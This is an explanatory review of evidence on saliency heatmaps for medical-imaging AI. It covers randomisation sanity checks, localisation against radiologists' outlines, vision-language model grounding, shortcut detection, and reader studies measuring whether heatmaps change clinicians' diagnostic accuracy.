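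Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but discards negative values each time it passes back through a ReLU. Its sharp, detailed maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs, the heart and the borders of the lungs, and a reader could easily mistake the result for evidence of medical reasoning.

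Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The map of a bird photograph still showed the bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random. A map of absolute values doesn't show this change, because attributions of 3, −2 and 0 look the same as −3, 2 and 0. The bird's shape remains visible because pixels that match the baseline get zero whatever the weights are, so part of the map comes from the photograph itself.

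A method that fails this test is a poor choice for checking a model, but passing is weak evidence that a method's maps are correct. A method that coloured the wrong regions would still pass if those regions changed with the model's weights.

The results of these tests also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. A good map should highlight the object its network was trained to identify. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this test, so guided backpropagation's original failure may be partly due to pictures with a single prominent object, which a map of almost any network will tend to highlight.

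Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) applied the weight test to medical images in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They tested eight methods on X-rays with pneumothorax or pneumonia. Five methods failed on the pneumothorax images and two on the pneumonia images. The researchers also scored localisation by combining how much of the disease a map covers with how much of the map lies on disease. For pneumothorax, the methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a segmentation model trained on outlines scored 0.404. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while a model trained on boxes scored 0.596. An output overlay is therefore the better tool for a hospital that wants to know where the disease is.

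### Maps against radiologists' outlines

Radiologists don't agree perfectly with each other, so Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured how well both radiologists and maps locate disease. To create the reference, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of chest X-rays from Stanford. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, and the researchers scored this group and seven map methods against the reference.

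Two measures compared each map with the reference outline. Intersection over union measures how much two outlined areas overlap, so a threshold first separated each map's warm pixels from its cool ones. The hit rate is more lenient. A map scores a hit if its single warmest pixel lies inside the reference outline. On one X-ray with a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the map had an overlap of only 0.078 but still scored a hit. The main comparison included only findings that the model had detected, so wrong diagnoses did not lower the maps' scores.

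Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods but clearly worse than the radiologists. On average, its overlap was 26.6% lower than theirs (24.0% in the version published in 2022) and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where overlap was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places on one image, as expected from a map with a coarse grid. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material). These often have vague borders, so radiologists may disagree about where to draw them, which would lower the human score.

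A model can also be very good at detecting something that its map fails to locate. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the model had an AUC of 0.969, but the warmest pixel fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the model or the map method causes such failures. The model might detect the device from something nearby, or Grad-CAM might highlight an area other than the one the model used.

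Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) found a similar gap using the same outlines in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They used X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to train two classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and uses attention to combine them. On 520 findings from the Stanford benchmark, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. The radiologists' hit rate was 88.8%.

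Part of the transformer's low score may be due to Grad-CAM, which was designed for convolutional networks. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each of the transformer's maps concentrated on the chest. Grad-CAM's results agreed poorly with those of two other methods, which agreed fairly well with each other. A developer could therefore change how focused the model appears by switching methods.

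Averages also hide large differences between findings. With the convolutional network, Grad-CAM hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time on X-rays from the NIH, but hit pleural thickening only 5.3% of the time on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi. The heart is in roughly the same place in every patient, so a map that always highlighted the lower middle of the chest would often hit an enlarged heart, whatever the individual X-ray showed.

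### Vision-language models

Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad tested this in four vision-language models: MAIRA-2 and MedGemma-4B, both built for medical images; LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical version of LLaVA; and the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5. They compared the models' heatmaps with radiologists' marks on three public collections of chest X-rays and an additional group of patients with pneumothorax. The study has been accepted at MICCAI 2026, a conference on medical image computing, according to The New Indian Express.

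The audit compared the models' maps with anatomical templates, which use averaged data to show where a finding usually occurs and contain no information about the individual patient. According to the Russian news report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"), the maps located disease no better than the templates on typical cases. Only MAIRA-2 and MedGemma beat the templates, and only on atypical cases, where the disease was far from its usual place. A map that ignores the image could therefore score well on a benchmark made up mostly of typical cases.

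When the researchers removed diagnostic information, localisation got worse. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggested to The New Indian Express that the diagnosis may come first and determine which areas the map highlights. A map produced that way can't serve as an independent check on the diagnosis. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in how well models locate findings on chest X-rays. GPT-4 did well on findings with a fixed anatomical position but did poorly on those whose position varies.

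Attention maps can do even worse than a template. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) measured how much of MedGemma's attention fell inside boxes around the disease on 637 X-rays. The coverage was 0.037, lower than for shifted boxes (0.042) or randomly placed ones (0.048 and 0.052). On the Stanford outlines, no method for explaining a vision-language model put more than 22% of its warmth inside the radiologists' outline, although the best method's warmest point fell there about half the time. Two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers did clearly better than chance on every measure, so neither the images nor the scoring can account for the failure.

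A likely explanation is that some of these models barely use the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) covered either the relevant region of an X-ray or an irrelevant one and checked whether the answer changed. If a model relies on the disease, covering the relevant region should change the answer more often. Some models ignored the image, and models that received only the text of the question were about as accurate as models that also received the X-ray. They could do this because some findings are more common than others, so the name of the finding is a clue to the answer.

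If a model answered from the text, no region of the X-ray supports its answer, so a bad localisation score doesn't show that the map is wrong about what the model used. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) therefore tests maps only on answers that are both correct and grounded in the image. The medical model Lingshu-7B answered about a third of the questions correctly, but only 4.9% of its answers were both correct and grounded. For the general model it was based on, the figure was 2.3%.

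Some researchers have tried to correct the models instead of the maps. *CheXthought* (2026) recorded where radiologists directed their attention on chest X-rays and trained a model on these coordinates and the radiologists' written reasoning. It then compared that model's Grad-CAM maps on 300 new images with those of a model trained on the reasoning alone. Adding the coordinates moved the maps closer to the radiologists' attention for consolidation and atelectasis but further from it for five other findings, including pneumothorax and pneumonia.

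Developers sometimes acknowledge these limits. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that drafts radiology reports, states that its attention maps are not outlines of disease. The questions "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Are there any rib fractures?" produce different maps of the same X-ray. The map is therefore not the same for every question, but the maps would also differ if each finding had its own fixed template.

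### What clinicians think of the maps

Clinicians can judge qualities that an overlap score misses. In the Hyderabad audit, MAIRA-2's maps overlapped most with the marked disease, but the two participating radiologists rated MedGemma's higher. The researchers think a broader map may be more useful because radiologists also examine the area around an abnormality to see how far it extends. If so, intersection over union gives a map a lower score for including an area that radiologists want to see.

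In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 heatmaps from a system that sorts chest X-rays by urgency and found 54.3% clinically acceptable. They gave 26.7% the lowest grade, mostly because the map highlighted a pacemaker lead or other hardware instead of the disease. The grades don't show whether the model relied on the hardware. The developers also tried stronger colours on 12 maps, and experts accepted only a third of them.

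Dermatologists have been more favourable. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues (2023) asked two dermatologists to assess maps from five methods on 100 images of melanoma. The dermatologists compared each map with the asymmetry, irregular border and uneven colour that doctors use to recognise melanoma. Grad-CAM's maps agreed at least partly with these features in about 94% of assessments, and those from the lowest-scoring method, Score-CAM, did so in about 85%. But partial agreement is easy when one lesion fills much of the photograph, since a map that covers the lesion will usually include some of its border and colour. Because all the images showed melanomas, the study can't show whether the maps would look as convincing on a harmless mole that the model had misclassified.

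Prostate MRI is harder, because the lesions are small and the surrounding tissue can look much like them. In a pilot study by Gulum, Trombley and colleagues (2024), *Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly by Radiologists?*, radiologists rated some of the methods poorly. They wanted maps that were precise, consistent and unaffected by noise. A blurred patch several times the size of a lesion isn't precise, even if its centre is in the right place.

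Most of these ratings come from very few people. Ud Din and colleagues treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, even if it is otherwise well designed, because one person's preferences can determine the result. By that rule, the studies with two dermatologists and two radiologists would have a high risk of bias.

### Plausible maps on wrong answers

A map that passes a randomisation test and falls on a sensible part of the body may still give no sign that the model's answer is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on their two classifiers, using images from the NIH, Stanford and the hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms, so a reliable warning sign would have been valuable.

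Plausibility was measured as the share of a map's warmth that fell on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills half the image and receives 80% of the warmth, the result is 1.6. A map with its warmth spread evenly scores 1. For the convolutional network, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites, for both correct and wrong flags.

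The researchers then calculated an AUC for telling correct flags from wrong ones. On the NIH images, the plausibility of the convolutional network's map gave 0.484, no better than chance. The model's confidence, measured by how far its score was from the threshold, gave 0.646. In Hanoi, plausibility reached 0.618, but confidence was better at 0.685. A check that combined the two, calibrated at the NIH, was at most 0.011 better at any site than one without the map.

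In Hanoi the combined check was worse. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the check learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often right. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to the mix of findings the model flagged at each hospital. A developer who had tested the maps only at the NIH could not have foreseen it.

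Both classifiers had passed the weight-randomisation test, because when the researchers randomised just the final layer, the new maps had almost no positive correlation with the originals. The maps depended on what the models had learned, and so did their mistakes. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, which is usually in the chest, as it is when the model is right.

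Checking whether a heatmap's warm areas fall on the chest is a crude version of what a radiologist does, since she would also consider their exact location and the tissue there. A finer measure might detect more errors. However, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, also warn that a plausible heatmap can accompany a wrong prediction. According to Chapagai and colleagues, that study made a more precise comparison, measuring the overlap between maps and marked boxes, and concluded that even good overlap isn't evidence of a correct diagnosis.

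### How maps helped expose shortcuts

Maps have been more successful in showing researchers what a model has learned in general. Some models learn a shortcut, a feature that often appears with the disease in the training images but has no medical connection to it. The hospital marker at the start of this section is an example based on a real case.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined networks trained on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient gives an AUC of about 0.86 on the combined images, without any information about the lungs.

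Researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Its heatmaps, averaged over many X-rays, were especially warm in the corners. In individual images, the researchers found that the network had learned to detect the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. These maps couldn't show whether a separate network, trained to detect pneumonia, also identified the hospital. Better evidence that it did was the drop in its AUC from 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals where it was trained to 0.815 on images from a third.

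DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined models that appeared to detect COVID-19 almost perfectly. The positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, and the models did much worse on images from new hospitals. Attribution maps often highlighted text markers and the edges of the image. The researchers also used a second network to alter X-rays to look more or less like COVID-19 cases, and this network changed some of the same irrelevant features. When they edited the images directly, for example by swapping the markers, the models' scores changed.

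A warm corner on a single map could be an accident, so both teams looked at many maps. Suppose a noisy map method colours a certain corner in 10% of images when the model doesn't use that corner, and in 30% when it does. A radiologist who sees one map with a warm corner learns very little, because a model that doesn't use the corner also produces such maps. A researcher with 200 maps would expect about 20 warm corners from that model and about 60 from one that uses the corner as a shortcut, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Averaging the maps helps for a similar reason. Disease appears in different places in different patients, so it blurs out, while a marker that is always in the same corner stands out.

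Looking at many maps doesn't remove errors the method makes every time. With a black baseline, integrated gradients tends to give more weight to bright pixels, and a metal token is among the brightest things on an X-ray. The corner with the token could look important on thousands of maps even if the model hardly used it. A researcher who suspects the token can cover it, move it or put it on a healthy patient's X-ray and see how the score changes. But a radiologist reading an X-ray has only that patient's map and usually can't run the model again.

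The images that go into an average also have to be comparable. When Chapagai and colleagues pooled all the findings that the convolutional network flagged, its maps seemed as concentrated on the chest at Stanford as at the NIH. When they looked at each finding separately, the maps for five of six findings were less concentrated at Stanford. Pooling had hidden this change because the mix of findings there was different. A hospital could take such a change as a sign that its images differ from the training images, but it would still need its own labelled cases to find out whether the model had become less accurate.

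## Whether a heatmap adds accuracy beyond the AI's answer

A heatmap that gives little warning of the model's mistakes could still help in other ways. It might draw a radiologist's eye to a small lesion she had missed, or lead her to accept correct advice she would otherwise have rejected. If so, clinicians who see the AI's answer with a heatmap should make more correct diagnoses than those who see the answer alone. Few studies in radiology and related fields have made this comparison, and most of those found little or no difference.

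One of the most detailed studies is *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024), in which 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents, read 25 MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumour. For each scan, the surgeon first decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. The surgeon could revise that decision after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap. The researchers chose SmoothGrad from 16 attribution methods because it reflected the model's decisions most faithfully in their tests, so the study did not rely on an obviously bad method.

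The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with both the answer and the heatmap. The gain from the AI's answer was statistically significant, but the further 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not (p = 0.35). The AI alone was right on 22 of the 25 scans (88%), about as often as the surgeons with both aids.

Six surgeons dropped out partway, which left 759 decisions at each assisted stage. After seeing the AI's answer, the surgeons changed 44 decisions, 36 of them for the better. After seeing the map, they changed 13 more, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse. Those four make up 31% of the changes that followed the map, which Ud Din and colleagues cite as evidence against heatmaps. But with only 13 changes, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 61%. Eight of the 44 changes that followed the AI's answer (18%) were also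 wrong, and the two shares are too uncertain to tell which is higher. Better evidence against heatmaps is that the surgeons kept the same answer after seeing the map in 746 of the 759 decisions.

Jin and colleagues think the maps had so little effect because they did not give reasons or describe clinical features. A neurosurgeon can usually see where the tumour is, but to grade it she has to judge its appearance, such as whether its centre contains dead tissue. A coloured patch over the tumour doesn't show how such features affected the model's answer.

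Many of the surgeons also had little interest in the maps. Before showing each map, the researchers asked whether the surgeon wanted an explanation. Twenty-three of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of scans, and five never did. The surgeons were more likely to want an explanation when the AI disagreed with them. The survey showed the map whatever the surgeon answered, but many of these surgeons would rarely have seen it in a product where the doctor has to click to open it.

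The study could have missed a small benefit, because the researchers estimated how many participants they needed from the effect of the AI's answer in a pilot, which was much larger than any effect of the map. Because the map always came last, the 0.8 points could also be too high, if a third look at the scan helped, or too low, if surgeons were reluctant to change an answer they had already given twice.

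### Gains on diseased eyes and losses on healthy ones

An average close to zero can also hide effects in opposite directions. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) tested ten ophthalmologists on 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes. The ophthalmologists graded the severity of diabetic retinopathy without help, with the AI's grades, or with the grades and an integrated gradients heatmap.

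The heatmap added little to the AI's grades in detecting retinopathy of at least moderate severity. Sensitivity was 79.4% without AI help, 87.5% with grades and 88.7% with grades and a heatmap, according to Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms*. Specificity stayed high in all three conditions.

The heatmap made grading more accurate in eyes with retinopathy but less accurate in eyes without it, according to *More on Deep Learning Algorithms to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, an Ophthalmology 360 article on a 2018 conference talk about the research. In eyes with retinopathy, accuracy was 48% without help, 50% with the AI's grades, and 62% with the grades and a heatmap. The 12-point gain from adding the heatmap is far larger than any other result in this area, though it comes from a press report of a talk.

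This pattern suggests that the map made the ophthalmologists more suspicious without making them much better at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones. Integrated gradients gives some pixels a high value in almost any photograph, even one of a healthy retina. An ophthalmologist who sees a few coloured specks may look for a lesion there and decide she has found one. Because specificity for moderate disease stayed about the same, many of the additional errors were probably healthy eyes graded as mildly diseased, which is less serious than sending a healthy patient for treatment.

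If a heatmap raises accuracy on diseased eyes but lowers it on healthy ones, its overall effect depends on how many patients are ill. Suppose it adds 12 points of accuracy on diseased eyes. If a quarter of the patients have retinopathy, a loss of 4 points on healthy eyes cancels the gain, since 0.25 × 12 and 0.75 × 4 both equal 3. If only one patient in ten has it, a loss of about 1.3 points cancels the gain. A heatmap that helps in a specialist clinic could therefore lower overall accuracy in a screening programme, where fewer patients are ill.

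### Results from other specialties

A study can avoid the problem of order by giving different aids to different clinicians. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* with 31 medical geneticists, who often diagnose rare conditions partly from a patient's face. For each of 18 photographs of children, the geneticists chose one of five genetic syndromes or "unaffected", once alone and once with help. For help, 18 geneticists received only the AI's probabilities. The other 13 also received scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had contributed to the AI's answer, and heatmaps made with DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input.

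Accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the group that saw only the AI's answer and by 3.1 points in the group that also saw the maps, or on average about one more face right out of 18 and about half a face. The difference between the groups could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the reported standard deviations puts the maps' added effect between a loss of about 12 points and a gain of about 7. The results are evidence against a large benefit in this task, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

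The researchers had also deliberately chosen photographs so that the AI was wrong on a third of them, which made the test hard for any aid. With that many errors, even the AI's answer alone helped only modestly. A more accurate AI would have raised both groups' scores, but wouldn't necessarily have changed the gap between them.

Ud Din and colleagues describe two smaller studies with similar results. Natali and colleagues (2023) added coloured attribution maps to AI predictions in a crossover study of 16 orthopaedists, and accuracy did not improve. Gulum and colleagues (2022) found no improvement when ten radiologists used attribution maps to look for prostate lesions on MRI. In a later study by the same group, radiologists complained that such maps were imprecise, which may partly explain the result.

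Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed AI output for diagnosing breast cancer, from confidence scores to maps of the tumour's location to enhanced maps with confidence values. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the clinicians were less accurate with the more detailed versions than with the simplest AI support. The clinicians also found the more detailed output harder to understand, and their trust in the AI did not change.

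One explanation is that the additional material distracted the clinicians from the image. But the most detailed version combined a map with confidence values, so its result can't be attributed to the map alone. If the clinicians all went through the versions from simplest to most detailed, they may also have been tired by the time they reached the last one. Ud Din and colleagues group the study with attribution methods, but a map of a tumour's location may be an output overlay, in which case the result is weak evidence about maps such as Grad-CAM.

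These studies may have tested poor heatmaps, and some evidence suggests that design matters. Famiglini and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of class activation map with 16 clinicians. The clinicians were more accurate with maps from earlier layers of the network, shown in traditional colours, than with maps from later layers, as Ud Din and colleagues report. Maps from earlier layers generally have finer grids, so they may have been easier to match to the anatomy. However, this result compares one map with another, and the better map might still add nothing to the AI's answer.

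### What a few readers and a fixed order can show

The largest improvements tend to come from very small studies. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, a drop from about 30 errors to one.

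The AI was right on about 99% of test images. If the radiologists did not have its answer during the first reading, they could have raised their accuracy from 96.7% to 99% by copying that answer in the second reading, without looking at the heatmap. Only a reading with the AI's answer and no heatmap could rule this out.

The 912 images do little to make up for having only three radiologists. More images give a more precise estimate of how these three read, but they don't show how much other radiologists would differ from them. Even if all three improved, that alone would be weak evidence. If the map had no effect and each radiologist were equally likely to do better or worse on a second reading, all three would do better one time in eight. With ten radiologists, the chance of all of them doing better would be about one in a thousand. The images were also not all independent cases. Nady and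 colleagues drew their data from 30,020 images of 790 patients, an average of 38 per patient, and neighbouring slices through the same chest can look almost identical.

More radiologists would not have solved the problem of order. Let $m$ be the true effect of the map and $p$ the improvement from reading the images a second time. If everyone reads without the map first, the measured gain is $m+p$, however many people take part. If half the readers start with the map, practice counts against it in their results, and the difference between their readings with and without it is $m-p$. Averaging the two halves removes the practice effect:

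$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m+p)+(m-p)\big]=m.$$

This works only if the second reading helps equally in both orders. It may not, because a radiologist who has used a map for an hour might search an image differently after losing it. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) use the term "skilling effect" for the change that remains after an aid is taken away. They distinguish it from the immediate effect of first using an aid and from the habituation effect, the further change as people get used to the aid. The full effect of an aid used all along is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.

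For example, suppose a new heatmap improves accuracy by 3 points because radiologists study it carefully. After a few months, they only glance at it and rely on the AI more, and the habituation effect is −4 points. The heatmap now lowers accuracy by 1 point, but a one-afternoon reader study would have measured a gain close to the original 3 points. The effect can also improve over time if people need to learn what the colours mean. In the retinopathy study, grading became faster over time under every condition and sped up most with the heatmap, so the ophthalmologists were evidently still changing how they used it or learning to ignore it.

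Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic aids dealt with such changes. They propose assigning some people to use the aid throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at randomly chosen times. A trial of heatmaps could use the same design but always show the AI's answer, varying only whether the heatmap appears.

The other positive result often cited for radiology has similar problems. In a study by Jungmann and colleagues (2023), four radiologists classified suspicious breast findings before and after receiving additional information from an AI system. Their accuracy improved, but Ud Din and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias. The study's title attributes the improvement to "algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures", which could include more than a heatmap.

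Such small studies can't establish how much a heatmap would improve a typical radiologist's accuracy, but they can show that a map sometimes changes a radiologist's mind, reveal a confusing display, and help researchers work out how many readers a larger trial would need.

### When the map comes with the answer

Many studies don't test the heatmap separately from the AI's answer. In 2020, for example, Rajpurkar and colleagues tested CheXaid, an AI assistant for diagnosing tuberculosis in patients with HIV. Physicians read chest X-rays either without help or with both CheXaid's prediction and a heatmap. None saw the prediction alone, so the study can't show whether the heatmap helped or harmed their accuracy.

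Studies in working hospitals are rare and have the same limitation. Carlile and colleagues (2020) deployed an AI system with Grad-CAM maps in an emergency department, where 45 physicians used it while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 pneumonia. The model was accurate, but according to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians did not change their diagnoses. This is evidence that the heatmaps did not make the AI's advice persuasive enough to change diagnoses in that setting. The maps could still be useful for reading X-rays, because the X-ray may be only a small part of an emergency physician's decision. The physician also knows the patient's symptoms and oxygen level and may have a test result.

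Liu and colleagues (2025) had a more encouraging result. Doctors at three centres graded narrowing of the carotid artery, the main artery in the neck, significantly more accurately with explainable AI that analyses ultrasound videos in real time. Ud Din and colleagues see the contrast with the emergency department result as a sign that the setting, the specialty and the design of the explanation all matter. The quality of the AI's answer could matter just as much.

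### A review of 51 studies

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Thirty-seven used attribution methods, and the rest used other explanations, such as similar cases. For each of six outcomes, they counted the studies that found a positive effect, a mixed effect, no effect or a negative effect, leaving out those that assessed the outcome only indirectly.

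| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference for an explanation | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

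The review accepts two baselines for the table's third row, AI without an explanation and no AI at all, so the table can't show in how many of the row's 23 positive results the explanation itself added accuracy. The glioma study is one of the 23 because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but 5.2 of those six points came from the AI's answer. Elsewhere in the review, Ud Din and colleagues correctly describe the same study as showing no significant benefit from the heatmap.

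Counting studies also gives a trial with four radiologists the same weight as one with 45 physicians. A meta-analysis would give more weight to the more precise studies, but Ud Din and colleagues judged the studies too different to combine.

Most of the evidence is also weak. The review rates 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 8 as low, a total of 52, although it includes only 51 studies. Only four tested explanations during the care of real patients or in similar conditions, and none measured whether patients did better. In one of the low-risk studies, by Mertes and colleagues (2022), the 118 participants were not medical experts, so its results may not apply to clinicians.

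The low-risk group also includes the studies of neurosurgeons, breast cancer diagnosis, emergency physicians and geneticists. Their designs differ, and the study of emergency physicians can't isolate the heatmap's effect, but none of the four found that a heatmap improved diagnosis. Results favouring heatmaps come mainly from smaller studies or opinion surveys.

### Ratings and performance

Clinicians' opinions of explanations are much more favourable than the accuracy results. Twenty of the 22 studies that directly measured usefulness in practice reported a positive result. Karagoz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays highly for clarity and trust, but the survey did not test whether the maps changed anyone's diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues found that 21 of the 51 studies collected experts' or clinicians' views of explanations without measuring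 any change in diagnosis.

A high rating may not even mean that the clinician understood the map. Ud Din and colleagues report that, in a study of 27 ophthalmologists and six types of AI output, participants often overestimated how well they understood an output. For example, a clinician who mistakes a heatmap for an outline of the disease may find it very clear.

The neurosurgeons rated how well the highlighted area matched their own clinical judgement at 6.1 out of 10 on average, but they disagreed widely about individual heatmaps. Their trust in the AI rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 after they saw its accuracy figures at the start. After 25 scans with predictions and heatmaps, it was 6.6, so using the AI with its heatmaps had not measurably increased their trust further.

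On a scale from −2 to 2, the geneticists who received heatmaps rated the maps' usefulness at −0.44 on average, compared with 0.54 for the AI's probabilities. More than a third of the ratings for the maps were the lowest possible. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless list this study among those in which clinicians viewed heatmaps favourably. They used an AI model to help extract data from the papers and checked the results by hand, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their interpretations. The review's account of a particular study is therefore worth checking against the original paper.

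Sümer and colleagues also checked whether the geneticists' ratings correlated with their performance. Geneticists tended to rate a map as more useful when their answer had improved after they saw it, but the correlation was only 0.15, so the ratings explained about 2% of the variation in improvement. Their ratings of the AI's probabilities, which they liked much better, had no significant correlation with improvement.

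## Whether heatmaps help clinicians reject wrong advice

A heatmap that makes all advice more persuasive can raise average accuracy even if clinicians catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, so researchers have to measure its effect on wrong advice separately. For that, they need many cases in which they know the advice is wrong. A good model makes too few mistakes for this, so most experiments use deliberately falsified advice.

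### Accuracy with right and wrong advice

Let $p$ be the share of cases in which the advice is right. A clinician's overall accuracy is then

$$A = p\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $A_{\text{right}}$ is her accuracy when the advice is right and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ her accuracy when it is wrong.

A team led from Johns Hopkins University measured both in an experiment published in 2024. In it, 220 US physicians (132 radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine) each read eight chest X-rays online. After looking at each X-ray, they saw a diagnosis that they could accept, edit or discard. It was attributed to "ChestAId", a fictitious deep-learning tool presented as about as good as an expert. Radiologists had prepared right and wrong advice for every X-ray, and each physician received right advice on six cases and wrong advice on two, chosen at random.

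All the advice came with an explanation. One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it.

| | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with a comparison image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
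| Advice wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |

If the advice is right in three-quarters of cases, the formula gives 75.5% for the boxes (0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 23.6) and 70.5% for the comparison images.

The boxes raise accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice is right and lower it by 2.5 points when it is wrong. If $p$ is the share of cases in which the advice is right, the boxes raise average accuracy when $7.5p > 2.5(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above 25%. Any AI worth installing would be right far more often than that, so the boxes would improve accuracy on average.

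The 2.5-point loss may be due to chance. It was not statistically significant, and a rough calculation that treats every reading as independent gives a range for the true difference, from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 6. When the advice was wrong, physicians did better with boxes on four of the eight X-rays and worse on the other four. Even if the boxes lowered accuracy by 11 points when the advice was wrong, they would still raise physicians' overall accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 60% of the time.

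Average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but a hospital may consider some worse than others. At $p = 0.75$, the boxes prevent 5.6 mistakes per 100 cases when the advice is right and add 0.6 when it is wrong. An added mistake would have to be about nine times as harmful as a prevented one to cancel the benefit. That could happen, for example, if the AI's errors were mostly missed cancers and the physicians' own errors were mostly unnecessary follow-up scans.

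The formula also treats $A_{\text{wrong}}$ as fixed when $p$ changes, which is probably false. A radiologist whose AI is wrong on a quarter of cases soon learns to be careful, while one whose AI is wrong once a week may stop checking. The 23.6% figure, from an experiment with frequent errors, could therefore be too optimistic for a very accurate product. It could also be too pessimistic because someone answering an online survey for a $10 gift card may check less carefully than a doctor with a real patient.

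Physicians did badly when the advice was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. One X-ray showed a pneumothorax on the right side. When ChestAId identified it, 153 of 158 physicians gave the correct diagnosis. When ChestAId suggested pneumonia instead, only 15 of 57 did. The researchers didn't record the physicians' diagnoses before showing them the advice, so some of the other 42 might have missed the pneumothorax anyway, but it is hard to believe most would have.

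Both groups saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether wrong advice is easier or harder to reject with boxes than with no explanation. In earlier research, marking the relevant region led to better decisions than giving no explanation, but only when the advice was correct.

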